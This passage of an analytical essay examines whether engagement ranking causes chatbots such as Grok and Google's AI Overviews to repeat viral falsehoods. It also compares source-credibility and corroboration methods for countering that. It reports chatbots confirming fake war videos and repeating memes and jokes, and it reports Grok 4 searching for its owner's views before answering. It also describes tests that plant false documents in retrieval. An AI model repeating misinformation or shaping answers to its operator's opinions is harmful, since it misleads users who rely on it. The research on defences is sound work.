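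For many questions, the context does include a better source. Most of the sources that Grok-2 cited about the German elections were official websites or mainstream news outlets. But in the first hour after an explosion, the only good source may be a fire service post with a few dozen likes, which the model can read only if the search returns it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time when the fire service's denial is in its context and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the denial reaches the context in 60 per cent of searches, the chatbot is right 56 per cent of the time overall. If engagement ranking lowers that share to 30 per cent, the chatbot is right 38 per cent of the time, although the model treats its sources the same way as before. The denial will sometimes be the most popular post, but even then the context may also contain several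 copies of the viral caption. In the birthday experiment, a single extra copy of a claim was enough to make all 13 models favour it over the government source.

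## Errors observed in deployed chatbots

A laboratory test can change one thing, such as the number of copies of a claim, and hold the rest constant. With a deployed chatbot, outsiders usually see only the question, the answer and perhaps some citations. To attribute a false answer to engagement ranking, we would have to know that the chatbot would have answered correctly if its search had ranked the same posts differently. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for any well-known error, but ranking is a much more plausible cause of some errors than of others.

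### Two trending headlines

The popularity of posts on X probably contributed to errors in two headlines that Grok wrote in April 2024 for the site's trending stories tab, which drew on popular posts. According to Wikipedia's article *Grok (chatbot)*, Grok could not search the web until November 2024, so it presumably wrote both headlines from posts on X alone.

One error was a Grok headline that accused Klay Thompson of vandalism. Grok may well have retrieved the jokes about "bricks" because of their high engagement, but the jokes were not false claims. The newest posts about Thompson were probably full of the same joke, so sorting by time might have produced the same headline.

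The other headline announced an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv that had not happened, and this time the posts themselves were false. Mashable reported that the topic seemed to have started trending after many paying X users posted copies of the same text. If so, the claim reached the headline because of the number of posts, not necessarily because any one of them had many likes. Ranking by likes could have helped if a well-known journalist's denial had more likes than the copies.

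### Grok's surname

In July 2025, Grok 4 told some users who asked that its surname was Hitler. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI explained that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'"

xAI's account is unusually direct evidence that a chatbot can retrieve viral material and repeat it as an answer, because xAI runs the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about ranking, since xAI did not say whether the search covered X, the web or both, or how it sorted the results. Many people were writing about Grok and Hitler that month, and few had any other reason to discuss Grok's surname, so a search ranked by date or meaning rather than engagement could easily have found the meme too. The posts were also partly accurate. Grok had called itself MechaHitler during an earlier malfunction, and it later treated the story of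 that malfunction as a fact about its name.

xAI fixed the problem by changing Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text said that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". It told the model to rely on its own knowledge and avoid searching, and xAI later added "even when asked". This amounts to giving X and the web a source weight of zero on one subject. It can work because xAI can tell Grok what it is by other means. The same instruction would be useless for a question about an explosion an hour ago.

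### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, advised people to add glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stick. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit about 11 years earlier.

No public evidence shows that votes played any part in the joke's retrieval. The joke answered the user's exact question, which is enough to explain why a search for relevant text would find it. Votes could have helped indirectly, since Poudel and Weninger's results suggest that popular Reddit posts are more likely to appear in Google's results. Google blamed sarcastic posts in discussion forums and said it would limit its use of user-written material where it could give misleading advice.

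The pizza error shows that a chatbot can repeat nonsense that never went viral, so a search system that ignored engagement would still need a way to detect jokes.

### A fake airport video

In March 2025, X made Grok free to use in replies, and people began tagging it under posts to ask whether the posts were true. That June, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, published *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an analysis of about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the conflict. Almost half of them concerned misinformation and verification.

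An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok answered 312 times. Before the post received a Community Note, 31 per cent of the answers described the video as showing real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3 per cent described it as showing real damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute.

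Users asked Grok about the video underneath it, so Grok did not need a search to find it. Engagement probably determined which video so many people saw and asked about, but that differs from the effect described in the first premise and could happen even if Grok's search ignored likes. The contradictory answers concerned the same viral post, so its popularity can't explain why some were right and others wrong. Differences in the users' wording or in the other material Grok retrieved could explain it, as could the randomness with which models choose words.

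Another fake video showed buildings collapsing after an alleged strike on Tel Aviv. Grok called it real several times, based on accurate reports of real strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, which made the fake more plausible. Ranking credible sources higher would not have prevented this error, because Grok was already using them but needed evidence about the video itself.

High engagement did not always lead to a false answer. A post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel had more than four million views. DFRLab checked over 170 of Grok's replies about it, and all of them said that Grok could not verify the claim.

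Grok made similar errors in the war that began on February 28, 2026. Factnameh, in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, found that Grok misidentified when and where footage was filmed, and gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English. Under the same ranking formula, a question in another language may retrieve different posts and so change the model's context.

### Audits that start from false claims

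NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that are spreading online. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 leading chatbots did so in more than 28 per cent of their answers to questions about ten false claims. NewsGuard ran the test again with ten claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), but readers have to request the report that contains the results.

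NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. More frequent web searching may not explain the whole increase, because the chatbots also stopped declining to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which cites NewsGuard's audit, reports that the share of questions they declined fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same year. In 2024, 18 of every 69 actual answers were false, or about 26 per cent, so the error rate among answered questions rose by 9 points instead of 17. Roughly half the increase came from chatbots answering questions that they would once have refused.

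The rates for individual chatbots are imprecise because they seem to come from small samples. Euronews (2025) listed false-answer rates of 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi, 40 per cent for ChatGPT, 17 per cent for Gemini and 10 per cent for Claude. The unrounded figures are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot. In that case, Claude gave three false answers, and a fourth would have raised its rate to 13 per cent.

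Chatbots did better in a newer test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false stories spread by or for Russia, China and Iran, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, which debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

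NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links overall, though Google's debunked most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. The comparison is useful because it shows how an alternative to chatbots performed, but reading a page of links differs from reading an answer in many ways besides ranking.

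Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about fake content and false claims circulating online. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, though this count does not show how often the chatbots were wrong. Some errors came after Full Fact had published an article on the claim, so a correction on the web evidently did not guarantee a correct answer.

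All three organisations started from falsehoods that were already spreading, so they cannot compare viral falsehoods with obscure ones. That comparison is needed to test whether engagement ranking contributes to the errors. Chatbots can also make such errors without using X's own search. Talbot and Olson (2025) reported in *AI False Claims Monitor* that six of 11 chatbots repeated a false claim about Chinese aid flights to Iran, as did the accounts that Grok and Perplexity run on X.

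Chatbots also make many mistakes on questions that are not based on viral falsehoods. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on a wide range of news topics. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This test is stricter than NewsGuard's because one wrong date in a long answer counts as an error, so the similar percentages do not mean similar reliability.

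### Grok compared with fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of Grok's use as a fact-checker. It covers 1,671,841 English-language requests to check posts, made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. For 100 of the posts, it compares the two bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
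| Grok's bot and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

These figures measure agreement with fact-checkers, not accuracy. The fact-checkers agree with each other only 64 per cent of the time, so even a bot that was always right would often disagree with them. If every rating were simply true or false, and the fact-checkers erred independently and equally often, each would have to be right about 76 per cent of the time to produce that 64 per cent. A perfect bot would then agree with them about 76 per cent of the time. The real ratings also included intermediate ones, which were involved in many of the disagreements between the two bots. The bots agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated, and on only 13.6 per cent did one rate the post true and the other false.

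Grok and Perplexity, whose search is not built around X, differed by only about 3 points. If X's ranking were a major source of Grok's errors, we might expect Grok to do much worse than Perplexity. But the bots use different models, and if Grok's is better, that could hide the effect of a worse search.

Versions of Grok that the researchers used through xAI's API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and their agreement did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Reading X may have made the bot worse, but the gap could also reflect other possible differences between the API and the bot, including the model version, system prompt, answer length and surrounding conversation. The bot also usually answers within about a minute, while a researcher who submits the same post weeks later may be using a model that can find the finished fact-check.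 To show that retrieval caused the gap, the researchers would need to run the same version with the same prompt at the same time, with and without posts from X. They would need to keep the search on and change only the order of the posts to show that ranking caused it.

The gap is smaller in a later version of the study. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites that version's figures for 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren do not specify in their summary whether Grok-3 was the bot or the API version.

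*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28 per cent of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. Those posts already had corrections from other users, so they may differ from the posts that people usually ask about. When Grok gave a clear verdict in Wack and Warren's sample of requests from early 2026, it judged the post to be true 51.4 per cent of the time.

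### What the chatbots cite

Citations could help to trace an error to a popular post, but Grok often gives none. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify Grok's answers and found that only 30.4 per cent linked to or named a source. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. When Grok does name sources, they are often conventional ones. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, found that it still relies on sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, although it has also spread false claims about breaking news, including the Bondi Beach attack.

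Google's AI Overviews always cite something, which makes them easier to audit. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. YouTube was the most-cited site, with 5.5 per cent of citations, followed by Wikipedia with 4.4 per cent and Facebook and Instagram with about 3.7 per cent each. Reddit had less than 1 per cent.

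That does not look like a preference for social media when compared with the other results on the same pages. The researchers rated sites from 0 to 1, using the same credibility scores as Mosleh and colleagues.

| | Cited in overviews | Other first-page results |
|---|---|---|
| Links to social and video platforms | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Links with a credibility score | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Average score of those links | 0.732 | 0.611 |

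Google's overviews relied on social platforms much less than its first page of results did, and the cited sites that had credibility scores were more credible on average. However, many links had no score, and most of these led to social platforms or to sites that organisations run themselves. Sites without scores can still be good sources, as nfl.com is for the American football league's fixtures.

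If the unrated links deserved an average score of 0.5 in both groups, the overall averages would be about 0.64 for the overviews and 0.55 for the first page. The overviews would still score higher with any other average, as long as it was the same for both groups. The result reverses only if the unrated links in the overviews are a good deal worse than those on the first page. If those on the first page averaged 0.6, for example, those in the overviews would have to average less than about 0.41.

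The result also depends on which first-page links are compared. The first three had an average credibility score of 0.753, compared with 0.736 for the overviews' sources in the same searches, and the difference almost disappeared among the first five. Someone who normally reads only the top few links would therefore not get more credible sources from the overview. A site's score is also a poor guide to any one video on YouTube, which hosts both news agencies and people who present footage of old explosions as new.

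The audit did not test whether likes or viewing time affected which videos Google cited. Video platforms can appear among the sources because they are large, because their pages match many queries, or because engagement raised the ranking of a particular video.

Low-quality sources can also enter chatbots' answers without being popular. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classified about 16 per cent of the cited sources as AI-generated. AI-generated text can be accurate, and detectors make mistakes, so this figure is not an error rate. Allaham and Diakopoulos also note evidence that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. A chatbot may therefore find poor sources because it cannot read the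 better ones.

### Other causes of the same errors

A shortage of good reporting can produce the same errors as a bad ranking. In the first minutes after an explosion, there may be no reliable account to rank first. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which Grok became more accurate when it had access to relevant professional fact-checks, and reports similar findings of its own. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models tested on more than 6,000 political claims did badly even with web search, but improved when researchers gave them selected evidence. These findings are good evidence that what a model reads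 affects its accuracy, but they do not establish that engagement is what keeps the right material out.

Models also invent things. Grok claimed that the fake airport video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. The ranking of posts does not explain this error. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of them. Most of these claims did not appear on any of the pages. For the rest, a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed. Some may have come from social media posts, which the researchers did not collect. Even if such posts supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5 per cent of all claims would still have no support.

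System prompts can change answers without any change in the search results. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok brought up claims of a genocide against white South Africans unprompted. In the statement explaining the surname error, xAI also said that Grok 4 had searched for the views of Musk or the company when asked "What do you think?" Such a search could bias answers even if every post on X had the same number of likes. To remedy this, xAI again added an instruction, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

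A user's question can also mislead the model. Unlike "Did this explosion happen?", the question "Why did the army blow up this building?" assumes that the building was blown up and that the army did it. Either assumption may be false, and a search based on the question may mostly find posts that share them. But when NPR asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. The rates in NPR's report combine neutral and leading questions, so they do not show how much the wording mattered.

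These causes can act together, so it may be impossible to assign a single error to one of them. A share of errors is easier to estimate. Let r₁ be the proportion of false answers with engagement ranking and r₀ the proportion with some other ranking of the same posts. If engagement ranking never prevents an error, the share of errors it causes is

(r₁ − r₀)/r₁

If the error rate were a hypothetical 30 per cent with engagement ranking (r₁) and 24 per cent without it (r₀), the ranking would cause a fifth of the errors. The audits of chatbots that use engagement ranking estimate r₁ at best, and none of them measures r₀.

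Grok can contradict itself within a minute, so one answer under each ranking would not be enough to measure the difference in error rates. Researchers would need about 850 independent answers under each ranking to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30 and 24 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Those answers would have to cover many events, because 850 answers about one airport video would mostly measure how convincing that video was.

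## Weighting sources by rated credibility

A search system could rank posts by how reliable their sources are, regardless of how many people liked them. Experts or a program would score each source in advance, and this score, called a source weight, would raise or lower the influence of everything the source publishes. The system can apply the weight before the search to determine which documents it can find, during ranking to change their order, or inside the model to change how much each document affects the answer.

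### Filtering before retrieval

The simplest method is to search only approved sources. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a service can rely on the sources in a curated collection, but the collection cannot cover every question. Open web search finds material of uneven quality for almost any question. If Grok's search is limited to the accounts of local emergency services, for example, it finds nothing when they have not posted.

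A looser filter searches all documents and then drops those that score below a threshold. This excludes a source just under the threshold but gives full weight to one just above it, which is hard to justify when the scores are rough. The other two methods keep low-scoring sources but reduce their influence.

### Reranking by type of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a very simple formula:

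score = similarity × source prior

Similarity measures how close a document's meaning is to the query's. The source prior is a fixed number for each type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.35 for unknown sources. The researchers chose these numbers by judgement rather than estimating them from data.

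Suppose the user asks about an explosion. A viral post repeats the words of the question almost exactly, while the fire service writes that crews attended a call and found no fire. With invented similarities, the scores are:

| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral post | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Fire service statement | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Similarity alone would put the viral post first, but the prior reverses the order. The statement must still be reasonably close to the query, because the system reorders only the 15 most similar documents before it returns five.

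The researchers used 120 documents about health. They wrote ten of these to resemble the test queries and filled them with false or misleading medical claims. Over ten queries, precision in the top five results (the share that were relevant) rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The gain was large, but the researchers defined relevance by topic, so it does not show that the results became more truthful.

The false documents' share of the top five is a better guide, and it fell only from 0.32 (16 of 50 places) before the change to 0.28 (14 of 50) after it. False documents lost places on four queries, kept the same number on four and gained on two.

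Even this small improvement came under favourable conditions. The researchers had labelled every false document as AI-generated or user-generated, so the formula gave them all a low prior. When they labelled false documents as stronger sources, the formula was less effective at keeping them out. Ten queries are also too few to establish much, and the researchers ran no significance test. The experiment tested only retrieval, not whether a model's answers improved.

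These priors would not change the order of results in a search of X. Every post there is user-generated, so the formula would multiply every similarity by 0.40. To change the order, somebody would have to rate accounts individually, or at least rate the fire service separately from everyone else.

### Ranking by agreement with trusted texts

A prior describes the source and not the document, so it cannot catch a reliable source's mistake. Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, instead scored each web page by comparing it with medical research. Their system first finds ten relevant sentences in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. A language model turns them into a short answer with references. The system then ranks web pages by

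score = 0.45 × topical relevance + 0.55 × factual accuracy

where factual accuracy combines two measures. One, with a weight of 0.65, is how far the page supports the generated answer, and the other, with a weight of 0.35, is how similar the two texts are. The researchers tuned the weights on a few queries that they left out of the final test.

They tested the system on two collections of web pages that human assessors had labelled for topic and credibility. On a measure combining both qualities in the top five results, its best version scored 0.215 on one collection and 0.230 on the other. BM25, which matches words, scored 0.105 and 0.144, and the best earlier system scored 0.182 and 0.192. These tests used credibility as a proxy for truth, so the gains are only indirect evidence of greater accuracy.

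The system also relies on the model to read the research correctly. In the researchers' own example, the query is whether 5G antennas can cause COVID-19. The model correctly answers that the link is a misconception and that no statistically significant evidence supports it, but it misreads the passage it cites. That passage is about people's reasons for refusing vaccination, and the result that was not significant was a difference between their answers.

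This method suits questions that researchers have already studied. If an explosion happened an hour ago, there would be no papers about it yet, and so no trusted text to compare the posts with.

### Credibility labels in the prompt

The third approach gives the model every document along with its credibility. The easiest way is to label each one, for example as "low", but models do not necessarily use labels well. Pan, Cao and colleagues therefore trained models to use the labels, a method they call credibility-aware generation (*Not All Contexts Are Equal*, 2024).

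Their labels have three levels, which we can number from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A document starts with a level R for relevance and loses one level each time its age T passes another multiple of a set threshold, but never falls below 1. The final label is the lower of that result and the source's reliability S:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/threshold⌋, 1), S)

A fresh, highly relevant post from an unreliable account has R = 3 and S = 1, so its label is low. Unlike in the multiplication formula, relevance cannot make up for a weak source at all.

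The researchers collected about 15,000 training examples with labelled documents. GPT-3.5 explained each correct answer by referring to the labels, and the models learned to produce such explanations. These labels reflected only relevance, so the later tests on age and source reliability were new to the models.

One of those tests used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Language models wrote fake news articles and tweets supporting wrong answers. The table shows how often each model answered correctly when three-quarters of the documents were fake.

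| Model | No labels | Labels | Labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

Each question had four options, so the three models did worse than random guessing when they had no labels. Labels alone raised their scores a little but lowered the score of the much larger LLaMA-2-70B from 43.0 to 27.9 per cent.

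Training on credibility accounted for only about 6 of the 23 points that the model gained. Pan and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B on similar data without labels or explanations, and that version scored 38.3 per cent when the test included labels. Credibility training added more on a set of questions about recent events, where the labels helped to identify outdated or irrelevant articles. The model trained on credibility scored 82.6 per cent on those questions, and the other version scored 58.9 per cent.

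The researchers knew which reports were fake because they had commissioned them, so every fake had a low source rating and every real article had a high one. A chatbot searching for news would have to rely on less accurate ratings.

### Changing the model's attention

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses credibility scores without retraining the model. As a language model writes, components called attention heads each give every earlier piece of text a weight that determines how much it influences the next word. CrAM reduces the weights of documents with low credibility.

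It first rescales the credibility scores s so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

s′ = (s − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

It then multiplies each document's attention by s′, leaves the question's attention unchanged, and rescales everything to add up to 1. Suppose that the fire service has a credibility of 10, a local newspaper 7 and a viral post 1. In one attention head, the result might be:

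| Text | Attention before | s′ | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Fire service | 0.20 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Newspaper | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Viral post | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The least credible document always gets a weight of zero, even if it is quite reliable. With scores of 10, 9 and 8, the adjusted heads would give the third source no attention. If every document had the same score, as posts from X might if the platform were rated as a whole, the formula would divide by zero.

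CrAM adjusts only some attention heads. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took about 100 questions, each with one false document, and adjusted the heads one at a time, measuring how much the probability of the wrong answer fell. They kept the heads with the largest effects. This selection matters because adjusting all the heads of Llama3-8B cut its accuracy on one set of questions from 36.9 to 22.4 per cent.

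In the main test, each model answered general-knowledge questions using four Wikipedia passages and one false article written by GPT-3.5. The credibility scores were either perfect or estimated by GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for Llama3-8B on two sets of questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No false article | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| False article, no protection | 16.0% | 36.8% |
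| Exclusion, GPT-3.5's scores | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| CrAM, GPT-3.5's scores | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| CrAM, perfect scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

A single false article roughly halved the model's accuracy, and CrAM recovered most of the loss. With perfect credibility scores, the model was more accurate than it had been without the false article. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because some false articles named the correct answer in order to deny it.

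Exclusion, which drops documents with low scores, also recovered much of the loss. When GPT-3.5 supplied the scores, CrAM beat exclusion by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and both sets of questions.

### Better scores or better methods

That lead did not hold up in a newer test. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, with one false document added to each question. When a language model supplied the credibility scores, CrAM did worse than exclusion in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and did better in one.

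Jiang and colleagues' own method scores individual statements instead of whole documents. It breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, and a language model rates the credibility of each from 0 to 10. The statement that Albert Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics, in 1921, would get a low rating because it is false. The system ranks statements by a weighted sum of this rating and their similarity to the question, then builds the answer from the highest-ranked ones. A document with one error can therefore still contribute its correct facts.

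With model-made ratings, the better of the two versions beat exclusion by 1.7 to 9.4 points. But the same version scored 9.6 to 15.7 points lower with those ratings than with perfect ones. This loss was larger than the gain over exclusion in all nine comparisons, so a developer would probably gain more from improving the ratings than from improving how they are applied.

A model can use what it learned in training to rate a claim about Einstein, but not a claim about an explosion that happened this morning. *CrEst* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating each document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other documents.

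None of these tests compared source weights with engagement ranking. The alternatives were ranking by similarity or giving the model the documents without protection, and the false documents had no likes. The results show that credibility scores can help a model that has retrieved a falsehood, but not how much a chatbot would gain by using them in place of likes.

### Expert ratings

The most common scores come from organisations that rate whole websites. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six such sets of ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. The raters generally agreed on which sites were better, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, although they used different criteria.

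Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single score from 0 to 1 for each website. Most sites had ratings from only some of the six sources, so they first estimated the missing ones. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the ratings that preserves as much variation between sites as possible. It captured 68 per cent of the variation. Mosleh and colleagues used the resulting scores in their study of news links, and Xu and colleagues used them in their audit of Google.

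Raters can be biased, and so can the people who choose them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes Media Bias/Fact Check, one of the six sources, as contested and centred on English-language media. Raters can also disagree widely about the same site. The left-wing site Common Dreams scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check but 0.03 with a panel of professional fact-checkers.

The usual response is to pool scores from several raters, so that one rater's quirks have less effect. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* take this approach. Pooling also covers more sites, because raters specialise in different topics and countries. But it cannot remove a bias that most of the raters share, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

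Choosing a threshold is also difficult. NewsGuard treats sites that score below 0.60 as generally failing to meet basic standards. Applying that threshold to other ratings would exclude 80 per cent of the sites rated by the fact-checkers but only 29 per cent of those rated by another organisation, Ad Fontes Media. These shares differ partly because the two groups rated different sites.

### Language models as raters

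Experts can rate only a limited number of sites, so developers may want a language model to rate them instead. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested how well models do this. In the 2025 version of the study, they asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, giving them only each site's web address. A model could answer −1 for an unfamiliar site.

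The nine models agreed closely on the 3,077 sites they all rated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Their average correlation with the experts was only 0.50. The models therefore probably share many errors, perhaps because they learned from similar text, and averaging several models' ratings would not remove those errors.

Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar address. Seven of the nine also significantly favoured left-leaning sites compared with the experts' ratings. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced this bias and brought its ratings closer to the experts'. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but Yang and Menczer found that larger models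 in the same family were not consistently more accurate.

Agreement with experts is also an incomplete test of a model's credibility ratings. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding AI Judgment* that models associate credibility with particular words and phrases, so a model may match an expert's rating without checking anything the expert checked. A propaganda site written in the style of a news agency could therefore get a higher rating than it deserves.

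Looking for evidence before rating a claim helps a model only if the evidence exists. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) gave GPT-4o access to a news archive and had it label claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-4o did worse overall with the archive than without it, apparently because the archive went back only to January 2024, but it improved sharply on claims from 2024. Every news archive also lacks coverage of an explosion in the first minutes after it happens.

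### One website, millions of authors

Rating whole websites works acceptably for newspapers but badly for social media. In the scores that Xu and colleagues used, facebook.com has a single rating of 0.41, and the only finer distinction they mention is a separate score of 0.83 for facebook.com/news.

Platforms can rate individual accounts instead. YouTube already does this by topic when it judges quality for its search results. This makes sense because a cardiologist's channel may be excellent on heart disease but unreliable on explosions. YouTube also says the importance of relevance, engagement and quality may vary with the type of search, so it can give authority more weight for news or health than for music, though it does not publish the weights.

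Account ratings would also make impersonation and hacking more rewarding. If a fire service's account had a prior of 0.90, anyone who took it over could put a false claim at the top of the results without buying any likes.

### Early mistakes and unrated witnesses

A source's average record may be a poor guide to its first statement in a crisis. If a fire service wrongly blames a gas main at first, a high source weight would rank that statement above a correct post from somebody on the street.

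But such mistakes are often about details. If a fire service wrongly blames a gas main, its statement is still good evidence that something burned, which is what the user asked. Pan and colleagues' formula could also partly remedy such mistakes, because it lowers a document's rating with age. With a threshold of two hours, a highly relevant statement from a reliable source would drop from high to medium after two hours and to low after four, while a fresh correction from the same source would start at high. The threshold would have to suit the event, since two hours is far too short for a question about medieval history.

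Eyewitnesses are harder to rate. A neighbour with 40 followers has no record, so under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors they would get a credibility rating of 0.40 as a user or 0.35 as unknown. The score multiplies this rating by similarity, which cannot exceed 1, so no eyewitness post could score above 0.40. A general page about fire safety on a government website, with a similarity of 0.50, would score 0.45 and outrank all of them.

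Source weights may still treat the neighbour better than engagement ranking does. A commentator with a million followers but no special expertise would get the same prior as the neighbour, so the more relevant of their two posts would rank higher, regardless of likes. A developer could also reserve a few places in the results for unrated sources. That would bring some witnesses into the model's context, along with some people who only claim to be witnesses, and both would get the same prior.

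## Weighting claims by independent corroboration

A system can also judge sources by their record, without outside ratings. If an account's earlier claims usually matched what other accounts said independently, its next claim gets more weight. Computer scientists call this truth discovery. It could give a useful weight to a local blogger whom no organisation has rated, as long as the blogger has posted about events that others also covered.

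### Scoring claims and sources together

The difficulty is circular. We need to know which claims are true to score the sources, and we need the scores to decide which claims are true. In 2007 Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu dealt with this in a program called TruthFinder, which starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, built on a similar loop:

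1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Use the accuracies to calculate how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose that accounts A, B and C have each said whether ten reported explosions happened. All three agreed about three of them. A disagreed with the other two accounts once, and B and C each did so three times. In the first round, A has only a 20 per cent chance of being right the one time it disagreed with both, because the two accounts against it are assumed to be as accurate as it is. The loop then estimates A's accuracy at 80 per cent and that of B and C at 68 per cent. Using those estimates raises A's chance to 47 per cent in the second round, and another update raises it to 58 per cent in the third, so the loop now favours A's answer over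 the majority's.

This calculation uses only information from the three accounts. Account A scores well because at least one other account usually agrees with it. That agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the accounts are unlikely to make the same mistake.

### How much each vote counts

Step 2 amounts to a weighted vote. For a yes-or-no question whose answers start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives a source with accuracy p a vote of

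weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

provided that the sources err independently, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. A source that is right half the time counts zero. One that is right less often has a negative weight, so its word is evidence for the opposite answer.

A news agency with an accuracy of 0.9 counts 2.20, and a post from an account with an accuracy of 0.6 counts 0.41. Suppose the agency denies the explosion and the posts report it:

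| Posts reporting the explosion | Their total weight | Chance that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent posts | 2.03 | 46% |
| Six independent posts | 2.43 | 56% |
| Six copies of one post | 0.41 | 14% |

It takes six posts to outweigh the agency, but six copies of the same post should count no more than one. A language model with repetition bias may treat the copies as independent sources.

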